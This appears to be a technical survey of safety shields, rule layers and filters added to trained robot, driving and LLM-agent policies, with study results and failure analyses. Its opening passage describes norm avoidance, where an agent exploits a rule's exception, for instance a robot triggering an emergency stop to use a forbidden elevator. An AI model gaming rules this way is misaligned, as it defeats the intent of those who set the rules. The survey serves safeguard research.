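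An agent can learn to exploit the exceptions that people write into a rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose a robot may use the staff elevator only when the public one is out of order. If the staff elevator is faster, the robot might learn to press the emergency stop in the public one so that it can take the staff elevator without breaking the rule as written. Banning the robot from the staff elevator entirely would remove this loophole, but could leave the robot stranded when the public elevator breaks down.

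Alcaraz also proposes an algorithm that extracts exceptions from data, since writing them all by hand is difficult. He notes that logical reasoning about norms often works poorly in environments that are large or continuous, or where the results of actions are uncertain.

### Requiring progress explicitly

Adding more blocking rules to restore a program's liveness can cause a deadlock. A checking program had found a run of the railway crossing in which passenger trains kept the freight trains waiting forever, so Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss added a rule that, in the first six rounds, a different kind of train must come between any two passenger trains. This caused a deadlock because, once the freight and maintenance trains had all come, nothing could lift the block on passenger trains.

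The next rule divided the first nine arrivals into three groups, each with one train of every kind. This met all the requirements but also ruled out many acceptable orders, such as F M M F M F.

With the must-finish flag, the programmer states the goal directly, and the engine has to keep the run live. One method builds a graph of all the program's states and permits only events that keep a live run possible. It preserves every acceptable order of events but has to visit every state. Another method gives a reward of 1 for leaving a must-finish state and −1 for entering one, then calculates which events can still lead to a live run. If the requirements contradict each other, this method eventually finds no event to permit, which alerts the programmer to the conflict.

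For programs with too many states to visit, Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss trained a neural network on the same rewards. They tested it on enlarged versions of the railway problem, the largest of which had an estimated 11.6 billion states. The median time to find a valid run was at most 35 seconds in every version. But the trained network produces only one run, and there is no proof that it guarantees liveness, as there is for the exact method.

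### Proving that an action always remains

Designers can also prove before deployment that a shield will never run out of actions. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for robots whose positions and movements are continuous quantities. Their proof concerns *realizability*:

for every observation o and shield memory h, there is an action a that satisfies all the rules

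Realizability is stronger than *satisfiability*, which requires only that some combination of o, h and a satisfies all the rules. The staircase and closed-room rules are satisfiable because the robot can obey both by waiting before the junction, but they are not realizable if the robot can start at the junction.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that measures distances with a laser scanner. Collision rules limit how far the robot may turn and move. A loop rule forbids it to repeat an action from the same position and heading while that action is still in the shield's memory. The loop rule sorts the possible actions into groups and treats all actions in a group as the same. If there are few groups and the memory is long, the rules can block every action.

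With a memory of 100 steps and three groups, the shield ran out of actions in 336 of 500 episodes. With five groups it ran out in 30 episodes, and with 30 groups it ran out in none. But the realizability check showed that the 30-group version could still run out.

The loop rule helps the robot reach its target. In one test, the researchers withheld the scanner data from a trained policy, which then crashed in 78 percent of runs and reached its target in 22 percent. The collision rules stopped the crashes, but the robot reached its target in only 40 percent of runs because many crashes became timeouts in which it moved back and forth. Adding the loop rule raised the success rate to 47 percent. Choosing the safe turn closest to the one the policy proposed then raised it to 69 percent.

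About 1 percent of the runs with the loop rule ended in a collision despite the proof. Kim and colleagues attribute this to obstacles that the scanner missed because it has a limited number of beams. The method also needs an exact model of how an action changes the robot's position. For rules that combine time and real numbers, a realizability check may never finish, so the researchers use only a class of rules for which it does finish. They also say their method does not run in real time.

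A shield that always leaves an action available may still block more than it needs to. According to *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024), designers using this logic usually do not compute the most permissive shield, partly because the computation may never finish, especially if the rules include liveness requirements.

### Checking a rule set before use

Katz recommends checking for deadlocks after adding each rule. A *model checker*, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, can do this. If it finds a deadlock, it returns the sequence of events that leads there, which the programmer can use to revise the rules.

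Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues added a *symbolic* model checker to BPpy. It represents large sets of states with formulas or diagrams instead of visiting the states one by one, as an *explicit* model checker does. It translates each b-thread separately and adds an end state that the program enters when no event is enabled, which makes deadlocks easy to find.

They compared it with BPjs, an explicit checker for behavioral programs written in JavaScript. The test programs were the water taps with extra cold-water b-threads, tic-tac-toe, and the dining philosophers, a standard problem in which neighbors at a table share forks. A full check covers all reachable states, while a bounded check covers only runs up to a fixed length. Times are in seconds, and each check was limited to one hour and 16 GB of memory.

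| Program | Events | States | Symbolic, full | Explicit, full | Symbolic, bounded | Explicit, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps, 90 portions, 1 cold b-thread | 2 | 182 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Taps, 90 portions, 2 cold b-threads | 3 | 8,462 | 5.3 | 215.6 | 99.1 | 102.0 |
| Taps, 90 portions, 3 cold b-threads | 4 | 519,151 | 7.4 | timeout | 121.5 | timeout |
| 3 philosophers | 12 | 106 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
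| 6 philosophers | 36 | 30,862 | timeout | 56.8 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 philosophers | 54 | 3,299,501 | timeout | out of memory | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21 | 69,502 | timeout | 1,852.1 | 26.1 | 750.6 |

The full symbolic check took 7.4 seconds on half a million states with four events, but timed out on about 31,000 states with 36 events. The number of events matters for learned policies because each possible output of the network is an event. Neither full check could finish the dining philosophers problem with nine philosophers. The bounded checks finished it in seconds, but they can miss problems that appear after their bound. Custard's rule against repeated outputs acts only after ten identical rounds, so a shorter check would miss any deadlock it causes.

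None of these programs contained a neural network. When a program does include one, Katz models it as a b-thread that may request any output after any input. A rule set that passes the deadlock check therefore will not deadlock with any network that has the same inputs and outputs, including a retrained version.

The same assumption can produce false alarms, because the checker reports a deadlock even if the real network would never take the actions that lead to it. The checker also cannot confirm good behavior that depends on which actions the network picks. In DeepRM, it would reject the claim that every waiting job eventually starts, because a black box might choose "pass" forever. A programmer who wants that guarantee has to enforce it with a rule. The check also assumes accurate inputs, as does the correctness proof for a shield.

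### When different people own the rules

In a system built only from vetoes, every rule's owner can stop any action and nobody can overrule them. Suppose the accounting department owns the cluster's budget rule and the operators own the rule against idle machines. A model checker can show both groups the case where their rules conflict, but it cannot determine which group should give way. If they rank the rules, somebody needs the authority to set the ranking.

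Alcaraz describes an architecture called Jiminy that determines which actions an agent may take by weighing the preferences and arguments of several parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. It can reach a decision even when every action breaks some norm. People can inspect its reasoning, but the outcome still depends on whose arguments the designers include and which arguments prevail.

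Brorholt and colleagues instead divide responsibility in advance. In their example, cars drive in a line, and each must stay more than 0 and less than 200 meters behind the car in front. No shield for a car in the middle can guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control the gap ahead. Every shield except the rearmost car's therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit its car, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this.

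The cars do not have to communicate while driving, and computing separate shields this way took seconds, whereas computing a joint shield took hours. But each car's guarantee depends on the guarantee of the car behind it. If the owner of the rearmost car replaces its shield with one that permits a collision, the guarantees for the cars ahead are no longer justified, even though those cars' shields have not changed.

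## Rules added to a policy that is already trained

A programmer can add rules to a trained network without access to its training data and without retraining it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many accidents the rules prevent and how much they interfere with the task. Katz did not measure either for his DeepRM and Custard rules, but Ashrov and Katz ran tests of this kind in 2023.

### A polite mode for Aurora

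Aurora is meant to send as much data as a connection can carry without causing congestion. It divides time into short intervals, and its neural network sets a sending rate at the start of each one. The rate stays fixed until the interval ends. The program then collects statistics on how the transmission went, and the network uses them to set the next rate.

In Ashrov and Katz's polite mode, three b-threads make Aurora yield to other traffic:

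- MonitorNetworkState watches the state of the connection and signals when to yield and when to recover.
- ReduceThroughput lowers the network's rate. It can drop straight to a fixed low rate, go down in steps or decay exponentially.
- RestoreThroughput either returns to the network's own rate at once or climbs back gradually, a policy called slow start.

In simulation, Ashrov and Katz tested the immediate drop together with slow start. They plotted both the rate the network requested and the rate Aurora used. The two rates matched until the monitor signaled Aurora to yield. The actual rate then fell to the fixed value, stayed there, and climbed again after the signal to recover. This cycle repeated as conditions changed.

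In a second test, Aurora shared a connection with PCC-IXP, a protocol that sets its rate with a hand-coded function. Aurora's throughput rose and fell with its sending rate, and PCC-IXP's throughput increased when Aurora lowered its rate.

The first test confirms that the b-threads do what the programmers intended. The second tests politeness more directly, but Ashrov and Katz only speculate that Aurora's yielding caused the other protocol's gain. A matching run in which Aurora never yielded would help show whether it did. Ashrov and Katz also present the results only as curves, without totals for how much capacity Aurora gave up or how long it took to recover, and they do not compare Aurora with a protocol designed to yield from the start.

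### A confidence threshold for TurtleBot

The TurtleBot network receives laser distance readings and the direction and distance of the target. The program picks each move (forward, left or right) at random, weighted by the network's probabilities.

Ashrov and Katz wrote two rules for a trained policy that steers a robot. The obstacle rule blocks "forward" when the laser reading ahead is below 0.22. The confidence rule redraws any move to which the policy's network gives a probability below a threshold. They wrote it after observing that agents that succeeded about half the time repeatedly made such low-probability moves, which often led to collisions.

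Ashrov and Katz tested the confidence rule on agents with success rates from 4 to 96 percent. Each agent ran a simulated maze from 100 random starting points without the rule, and then again with it. Collisions fell considerably, though by less for the stronger agents. Ashrov and Katz suggest that stronger agents give their moves higher probabilities, so the rule intervenes less often. The number of successful runs generally rose. They think agents with success rates between 16 and 70 percent had learned the way to the target but needed help avoiding obstacles.

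Successful runs also took fewer steps on average. However, the rule changed which runs succeeded, so the two averages cover different sets of runs.

The experiment measured only the confidence rule, which uses no information about obstacles, so its results do not show what a hand-written obstacle rule achieves. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to driving into a wall, the confidence rule allows the move. The wheeled robot of Kim, Corsi and colleagues gives more direct evidence about collision rules. Those rules stopped its crashes, but many of the runs that would have crashed timed out instead.

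The gain may also come simply from making the robot's choices less random. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.2 to forward, 0.5 to left and 0.3 to right. The table shows how the threshold changes what the robot does.

| Threshold | Forward | Left | Right | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
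| 0.6 | – | – | – | no limit |

As the threshold rises, the robot behaves more like one that always takes its most probable move. Ashrov and Katz did not test such a robot. If it did as well as the robot with the threshold, the threshold would be unnecessary.

At a threshold of 0.6, the robot never moves, because every redraw uses the same probabilities and the rule rejects all three moves. With three moves, the highest probability is always at least 1/3, so a threshold of 1/3 or less leaves at least one acceptable move. A higher threshold can reject all three moves when their probabilities are nearly equal.

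Even a low threshold can cause a deadlock when combined with the obstacle rule. Suppose the network gives forward 0.7, left 0.2 and right 0.1, and the threshold is 0.25. If there is an obstacle ahead, the obstacle rule blocks forward and the confidence rule rejects both turns. The rules conflict when the network is confidently wrong, which is when the robot most needs the obstacle rule. For the version that uses a modifier scenario, Ashrov and Katz suggest lowering the threshold when no move passes.

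### SafetyNet and the fallback that can drive

Many driving networks propose a *trajectory*, the car's planned position and speed over the next few seconds. A rule can check the whole plan before the car follows it. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to imitate 300 hours of human driving and added a layer of hand-written checks.

The layer rejects a trajectory if it exceeds limits on acceleration, turning or jerk, breaks a traffic rule, or comes too close to the predicted position of another road user. It then generates alternatives that follow the lane while keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and picks the acceptable one closest to the network's proposal.

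Vitelli and colleagues tested the system on recorded 25-second scenes from Palo Alto and San Francisco. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Network alone | With the rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
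| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Passive driving increased by 29.5 percent, which Vitelli and colleagues consider a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions. The car was driving passively when it was behind the human driver's position and more than 5 meters per second slower than the human driver had been.

With the rule-based fallback layer, collisions stayed near zero even when the network had trained on only a few hours of driving. This suggests that most of the safety comes from the layer, which can follow a lane and keep its distance without the network. Vitelli and colleagues do not report how the layer drives alone, so it is unclear how much the network contributes.

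The system also drove a real car for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with human safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. The distance is too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, which would mean fewer than one collision in 150 miles.

The layer still missed some dangers. In one simulated scene, it accepted a trajectory near the line between opposing lanes because no rule limited how close the car could get to it. When an oncoming car suddenly changed speed, the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance.

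A fallback can also make a system less stable if it runs too often. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) describes shields whose backup is a simple linear controller, which typically stabilizes a system less well than the neural policy does. The shield uses the backup only when the backup's command differs from the neural policy's by more than a threshold. A search program tunes this threshold to reduce safety violations while avoiding unnecessary interventions.

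Separate safety layers now run on commercial robotaxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its driving model generates. But Waymo (2026) calls its trajectory monitor "AI-based", so the monitor is not simply a set of hand-written rules.

### Five traffic rules on unfamiliar roads

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added five rules to TFv6, a network that drives from camera, laser and radar data. Four limit throttle and braking, and cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth limits how sharply the car may steer at high speed.

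The red-light rule, for example, calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the distance d before the line, if it can brake at rate a:

v_stop = √(2 · a · d)

It then limits the throttle command u, which runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle:

u ≤ (v_stop − v) / v_comfort

Here v is the current speed, and v_comfort is a constant that sets how strongly the rule reacts. With 12 meters left and braking at 6 meters per second squared, v_stop is 12 meters per second. If the car is traveling at 15 meters per second and v_comfort is 10, the limit is −0.3, so the car has to brake at 30 percent or more.

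When several rules apply, the command cannot exceed the lowest limit. Suppose the network outputs 0.6, the red-light rule allows at most −0.3 and another rule allows at most 0.2. The car brakes at 30 percent, which is the permitted command nearest to the network's output.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the rules in simulation on 100 pairs of short routes, running each route three times. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts like those in training and the other uses unfamiliar ones.

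| Measure | Familiar, network alone | Familiar, with rules | Unfamiliar, network alone | Unfamiliar, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On the unfamiliar routes, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of runs, collisions with vehicles from 4.7 to 3.3 percent, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7 percent. The pedestrian figures correspond to about 19 and 9 runs out of 300, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

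The car also drove more slowly. It fell below the minimum speed in 92.0 percent of runs, up from 72.3 percent, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score hardly changed because it penalizes delays as well as collisions. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a crash as different kinds of outcome.

The rules can stop the car but cannot find another route. In one case the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the rules held the car still until time ran out. On the Bench2Drive driving tests, the rules lowered the network's success rate from 99.0 to 94.8 percent.

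The scores for the network alone come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the version with rules themselves. Both runs used the same weights and test procedure, but rerunning the network alone on the same machines would make the comparison more reliable. The team tested all five rules together, so the results do not show which ones prevented the collisions.

### Replacing the plan as well as checking it

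Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, developed a program that starts from a driving network's three-second trajectory and searches for alternatives that make more progress along the route and stay farther from other road users. A separate clearance test then discards every candidate that comes within 5 centimeters of where another road user is likely to be.

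The car follows the best remaining candidate. If none remains, it follows the center of its route at its current speed. A radar-based rule can slow or stop it in either case.

Hu and colleagues added the program to VAD, a driving network, without retraining it. On 220 simulated routes, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 20.9 to 28.6 percent. Collisions fell 17 percent, from 117 to 97. The car also drove farther, so collisions per kilometer fell by more, from 8.19 to 5.62.

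They then removed parts of the program one at a time and repeated the test on the first 36 routes.

| Version | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| No clearance test | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |
| No radar rule or added braking control | 22 | 16 | 4.98 |
| No reward for progress | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |

The clearance test is the part most like a veto. Removing it raised collisions from 10 to 17 while the distance driven stayed almost the same, so the test did more than slow the car down. The version without a reward for progress had the fewest collisions, but a low collision count is hard to interpret without a measure of progress, because a stalled car may never reach the dangerous part of its route.

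A stricter test would have left the car without a plan more often. The program checks only the most likely movement of each road user. It found no acceptable candidate in 11.2 percent of a set of development cases. When Hu and colleagues also checked every movement with a probability of at least 10 percent, the share rose to 22.6 percent.

The search is slow. VAD takes about 132 milliseconds per step and the added program takes another 100, while a car that updates its controls 20 times a second has only 50 milliseconds per update. The simulator pauses until each calculation finishes, so the results do not include the effects of this delay.

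Hu and colleagues also tried the program with two other networks, on only 11 routes each. With UniAD, collisions fell from 17 to 9 and average route completion rose slightly. With DriveTransformer, collisions fell from 20 to 5, but average route completion dropped from 85.4 to 71.1 percent.

Some planners can avoid an emergency stop if they receive the safety layer's constraints early enough. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a system that sends these constraints back to the planner. In tests with simulated faults in obstacle detection, one planner could change its route in time, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In another simulator, where the planner replanned too late or not at all, every run ended early.

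### A learned filter on a weak and a strong policy

Some accidents are hard to describe in a rule. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Whether the candy falls out depends on how the soft bag bends and where the candy is inside it, which the cameras cannot fully show.

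The filter built by Nakamura and colleagues consists of neural networks instead of hand-written rules, but it also works with a policy that is already trained. One network predicts what will happen after the proposed action. Another, trained on images that people had labeled, recognizes spills. A third estimates whether the robot could still avoid a spill after the action, much as a shield checks whether a state belongs to the winning region. If the estimate is too low, a separate safety policy takes over. The researchers trained the prediction network on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills.

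The researchers tested the same filter on two policies, each trained on 100 human demonstrations. The strong policy learned from careful lifts. The weak one learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the researchers had sealed the opening so nothing could fall out.

| Policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
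| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The spills also became smaller. The weak policy alone often spilled about 85 percent of the bag. With the filter, three of its four spills involved a single Skittle and the fourth involved 24 percent of the bag.

The filter did not appear to harm the strong policy, but a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in 15 runs. Nakamura and colleagues also counted only runs in which the robot grasped the bag, so the results cannot show whether the filter made the robot fail to grasp it more often.

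One study compared its filter with SQRL, which blocks an action if the estimated risk of an accident is above a threshold. In the simulated task, a robot had to pick up a green block without knocking over the red blocks on either side. Each version ran from 50 starting positions.

| Version | Success | Red block knocked over | Task unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
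| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold reduced accidents by only 6 percentage points and left 70 percent of runs unfinished. The latent safety filter prevented more accidents and left no run unfinished, although one run in five still ended in an accident.

The real robot's filter ran 15 times a second. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table, but failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues think the prediction network could not predict how these stiffer bags would move. They did not compare the filter with a simple hand-written rule, such as a limit on how fast the arm may lift, which might have worked for several kinds of bag.

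### Comparing the designs

Safeguards tend to help most where the policy is weak. TurtleBot's confidence rule helped the stronger agents less, the traffic rules helped TFv6 on unfamiliar routes but made it slightly worse on familiar ones, and the Skittles filter improved only the weak policy. A strong policy leaves few accidents for a safeguard to prevent, but unnecessary interventions can still slow it down.

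The confidence rule requires only the move probabilities from the policy, while the traffic rules use the network's own object detections and planned path, supplemented by radar. A detection error can therefore cause both the network and the rules to err, although radar may still detect an object that the network misses.

How strongly these safeguards interfere is hard to compare because most of the studies don't report it in the same way. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) defines three useful measures for cruise control: the share of steps in which the filter changes the action, the average size of the change, and the share of steps in which an emergency action takes over. SafetyNet's figure of 7.9 percent of driving time is close to the first measure, but it comes from the road test, while the collision rates come from simulation.

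Two further baselines would help explain the results. Running the fallback alone would show whether the network still contributes to performance. The other baseline is a safeguard that intervenes equally often but at random times. If it prevented nearly as many collisions, much of the benefit would come from slowing the car down rather than from the content of the rules.

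## Blocked policies in states they never trained in

A policy can fail after a safety filter correctly blocks its action, even when the replacement action is safe. Suppose a robot arm has learned to carry a sponge to a basket from demonstrations that all followed a straight line, and someone puts a box on that line. As the arm gets close, the filter changes the proposed movement, and the arm moves to the left of the box. No demonstration passed through this position, and the wrist camera now shows the basket from an unfamiliar angle. The policy still outputs movements, but they may be wrong. The arm may head back toward the line, where the filter blocks it again, or open the gripper too early and drop the sponge.

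This is *covariate shift*, a difference between the states a policy encounters in use and the states it trained on. Huang and colleagues write p₀(s) for how often each state s occurs in ordinary demonstrations and p_S(s) for how often it occurs when the policy runs with a safety filter. The table uses invented numbers for the arm.

| Position of the arm | Share in training, p₀ | Share with the filter, p_S | Network's error rate there |
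|---|---|---|---|
| On the straight line | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1% |
| Left of the line | 0.02 | 0.38 | 30% |
| Right of the line | 0.02 | 0.02 | 30% |

Over the training states, the network errs about 2% of the time (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 30%). With the filter running, it errs about 13% of the time (0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 30%), although its parameters have not changed. A test without the filter would not reveal the higher error rate.

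### Errors that grow over an episode

Imitation learning has the same problem even without a filter, because a policy's own mistakes can take it to unfamiliar states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visited. Over T steps, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average if mistakes did not affect later states, but because they do, the average can reach T²ε. With a 1 percent error rate and 50 steps, that is 25 mistakes instead of 0.5.

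*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if it cannot recover, it also fails at every remaining step.

A block can start the same process even if the network has made no mistake by the expert's standards. Suppose each step has a 2 percent chance of a block that pushes the system off its usual path. The chance of at least one such block in 50 steps is

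1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The cost depends on whether the policy can find its way back.

| Episode length | Episodes with at least one displacing block | Average steps lost if the policy never recovers | Average steps lost if each block costs 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 64% | 18.8 | 3 |
| 100 steps | 87% | 57.5 | 6 |

Doubling the length of the episode triples the loss for a policy that never recovers, but only doubles it for one that does. (The calculation treats blocks as independent. Real ones cluster around obstacles, so some episodes have none and others have many.)

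Ross and colleagues prove a similar result for mistakes. The loss from them grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps and the policy rarely errs in the states it reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger, works toward the second condition by running the learned policy, asking the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, adding the answers to the training data and retraining.

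### Two robot tasks with an obstacle in the way

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published a direct test of how a filter affects task success, using a method they call InteR-VLA. A robot arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close an open drawer. They used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

Each policy trained on 200 demonstrations of its task. The first 50 followed the direct path, and the other 150 were of one of three kinds:

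- *Direct* demonstrations followed the same path, with obstacles in view but not in the way.
- *Varied* demonstrations had no obstacles in the way and took curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right.
- *Avoiding* demonstrations had an obstacle on the direct path and went above it or around either side.

In the main test, an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot finished its task, with 20 runs per condition.

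| Task and model | Direct, no filter | Direct, with filter | Varied, with filter | Avoiding, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter raised the share of runs that avoided the obstacle from 0 to 100 percent in every row, but in three of the four rows it lowered task success for the policies trained on direct paths.

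π0.5's successful runs fell from 6 to 1 on the sponge task and from 9 to 1 on the drawer task. The drawer result is stronger evidence because, by Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 0.8 percent of the time for the drawer, compared with 9 percent for the sponge.

On the sponge task, by contrast, GR00T's successful runs rose from 7 to 8. One extra run could easily be chance, but hitting an obstacle can also spoil a run, so a filter may remove one cause of failure while adding another. On the drawer task, GR00T's successful runs fell from 14 to 8.

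In further tests, the variety of the demonstrations seemed to matter more than their number. With the same number of demonstrations, policies succeeded more often when they were trained on more ways around the obstacle. π0.5 still completed the sponge task in 50 to 60 percent of runs when trained on 50 extra varied or avoiding demonstrations instead of 150. When the obstacle had an unfamiliar size, type or location, the success rates of policies trained on direct paths were at least 20 percentage points lower than those of policies trained on varied or avoiding demonstrations.

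Avoiding demonstrations from one task also helped with the other. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task. The policy then closed the drawer in 65 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent after direct demonstrations alone.

The new data did not replace the filter. The table shows how often π0.5 completed a run of the sponge task without a collision.

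| Obstacle | Varied, no filter | Avoiding, no filter | Either, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in data collection | 80% | 65% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | 50% | 35% | 100% |

Without a filter, the policy trained on direct paths always hit the obstacle, while the one trained on varied paths missed it in 16 of 20 runs. The filter therefore probably had less to correct after varied training, so some of the gain in success may come from fewer corrections rather than better behavior after them. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the filter intervened or a measurement of p_S, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

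### From continuous corrections to discrete vetoes

The filter in these experiments changes a continuous movement. Many hand-written rules instead remove one action from a short list, and there is only indirect evidence that this causes the same problem.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with episode length when actions are continuous. For example, a deviation of 1 millimeter that grew by 10 percent per step would reach 117 millimeters after 50 steps. Exponential growth can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a single push dies out by itself. When actions come from a list, the error grows at most polynomially, for example with the square of the episode length.

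A network that chooses from a short list of actions can match the expert exactly in most states, but one that outputs a steering angle or an arm movement is almost always slightly off. The proof for stable systems covers smooth policies that learn only from demonstrations and always respond to a state in the same way, apart from simple added noise. In simulation, policies that output several actions at a time had much smaller errors. Many current robot models work this way, so the exponential growth in error may not apply to them.

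The theorems concern a policy's own mistakes, and a veto is a different kind of disturbance. How unfamiliar the state after a veto is depends on the task and the training. In DeepRM, blocking the choice of an empty slot may cause the scheduler to start the job in slot 2. It did this many times in training, so the resulting state is familiar. DeepRM also learned by drawing actions at random, which took it beyond its preferred sequence of actions. A policy that only imitated an expert lacks this experience, even if it chooses its actions from a list.

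A veto can also have a large effect in a single step. If a rule stops a car from taking its exit, the car continues along a road that may not appear in its training data. By contrast, a robot that turns left on the spot can turn back. On this reasoning, discrete vetoes should do the least harm to policies that explored widely and can undo their actions. A simulation could test this by blocking actions at random and comparing success after blocks that lead to common states and blocks that lead to rare ones.

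### When the policy proposes the same action again

A veto can also trap a policy in a state that was common in its training. For example, a robot that has stopped in front of a stationary obstacle may propose moving forward at every step, and the rule blocks the move each time.

The loop can also take two steps. Suppose a rule blocks "forward" because of a pillar, and the robot turns left instead. The way ahead is now clear, but the target is to the right, so the policy turns right to face it, which puts the pillar in front of the robot again.

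Such loops also occur without a veto. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) shows a simulated TurtleBot that alternates between right and left turns forever. The researchers had kept only policies that succeeded at least 96 percent of the time in training. The policy and the simulator are deterministic, so once the sensor readings repeat, the actions repeat. In an almost identical scene, an extra obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left changed the readings, and the robot reached its target.

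Some randomness may therefore help. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports fewer repeated action sequences when observations were noisier, and higher success when there were fewer repetitions (the correlation between repetition and success was −0.69). This doesn't prove that the noise caused the improvement, but it is consistent with the TurtleBot example.

A policy can still get stuck in a loop when it has a record of its earlier actions. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a language model that solves tasks by calling software tools and receives a record or summary of its earlier calls. They added a blocker that refuses any call the model has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. Separately, they trained the model on its own loops to prefer the first later action that broke a loop over the repeated action.

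| Measure | No change | Blocker | Training | Training and blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model proposed a repeated call | 69.8% | 71.3% | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Tasks in which a repeated call ran and returned nothing new | 57.3% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps per task | 15.00 | 14.71 | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| Tasks solved | 25.1% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 27.7% |

The blocker stopped most repeated calls from running but did not make the model propose fewer of them. Each refused proposal still used up a step. Training removed most of these proposals but hardly changed the share of tasks solved.

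Chen and colleagues also changed the untrained model's history at points where it had looped on an action. Before it had ever run the action, the model chose it 73.7 percent of the time. With an added note that it had proposed the action but not run it, the rate was 73.9 percent. The rate fell to 29.0 percent when the note also included what the action would return, and was 16.5 percent with the full record of the earlier run.

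The policy proposed the vetoed action but did not run it, so a bare record of the veto may do little to prevent a repeat. But the note in this test did not mention a rule or a reason, and a message that explains the veto might work better.

### Wider demonstrations

Varied demonstrations make the states after a correction more familiar. Huang and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences between them. In the invented example, the distance between p₀ and p_S is

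|0.96 − 0.60| + |0.02 − 0.38| + |0.02 − 0.02| = 0.72

If varied demonstrations spend 40 percent of their time on the line and 30 percent on each side, their distance from p_S is 0.56, so they match filtered operation better than the direct demonstrations do. Huang and colleagues prove that adding any number of such demonstrations to the direct ones brings the training data closer to p_S. When 150 of 200 demonstrations are varied, 54 percent of the time in the training data is on the line and 23 percent is on each side, and the distance falls to 0.42.

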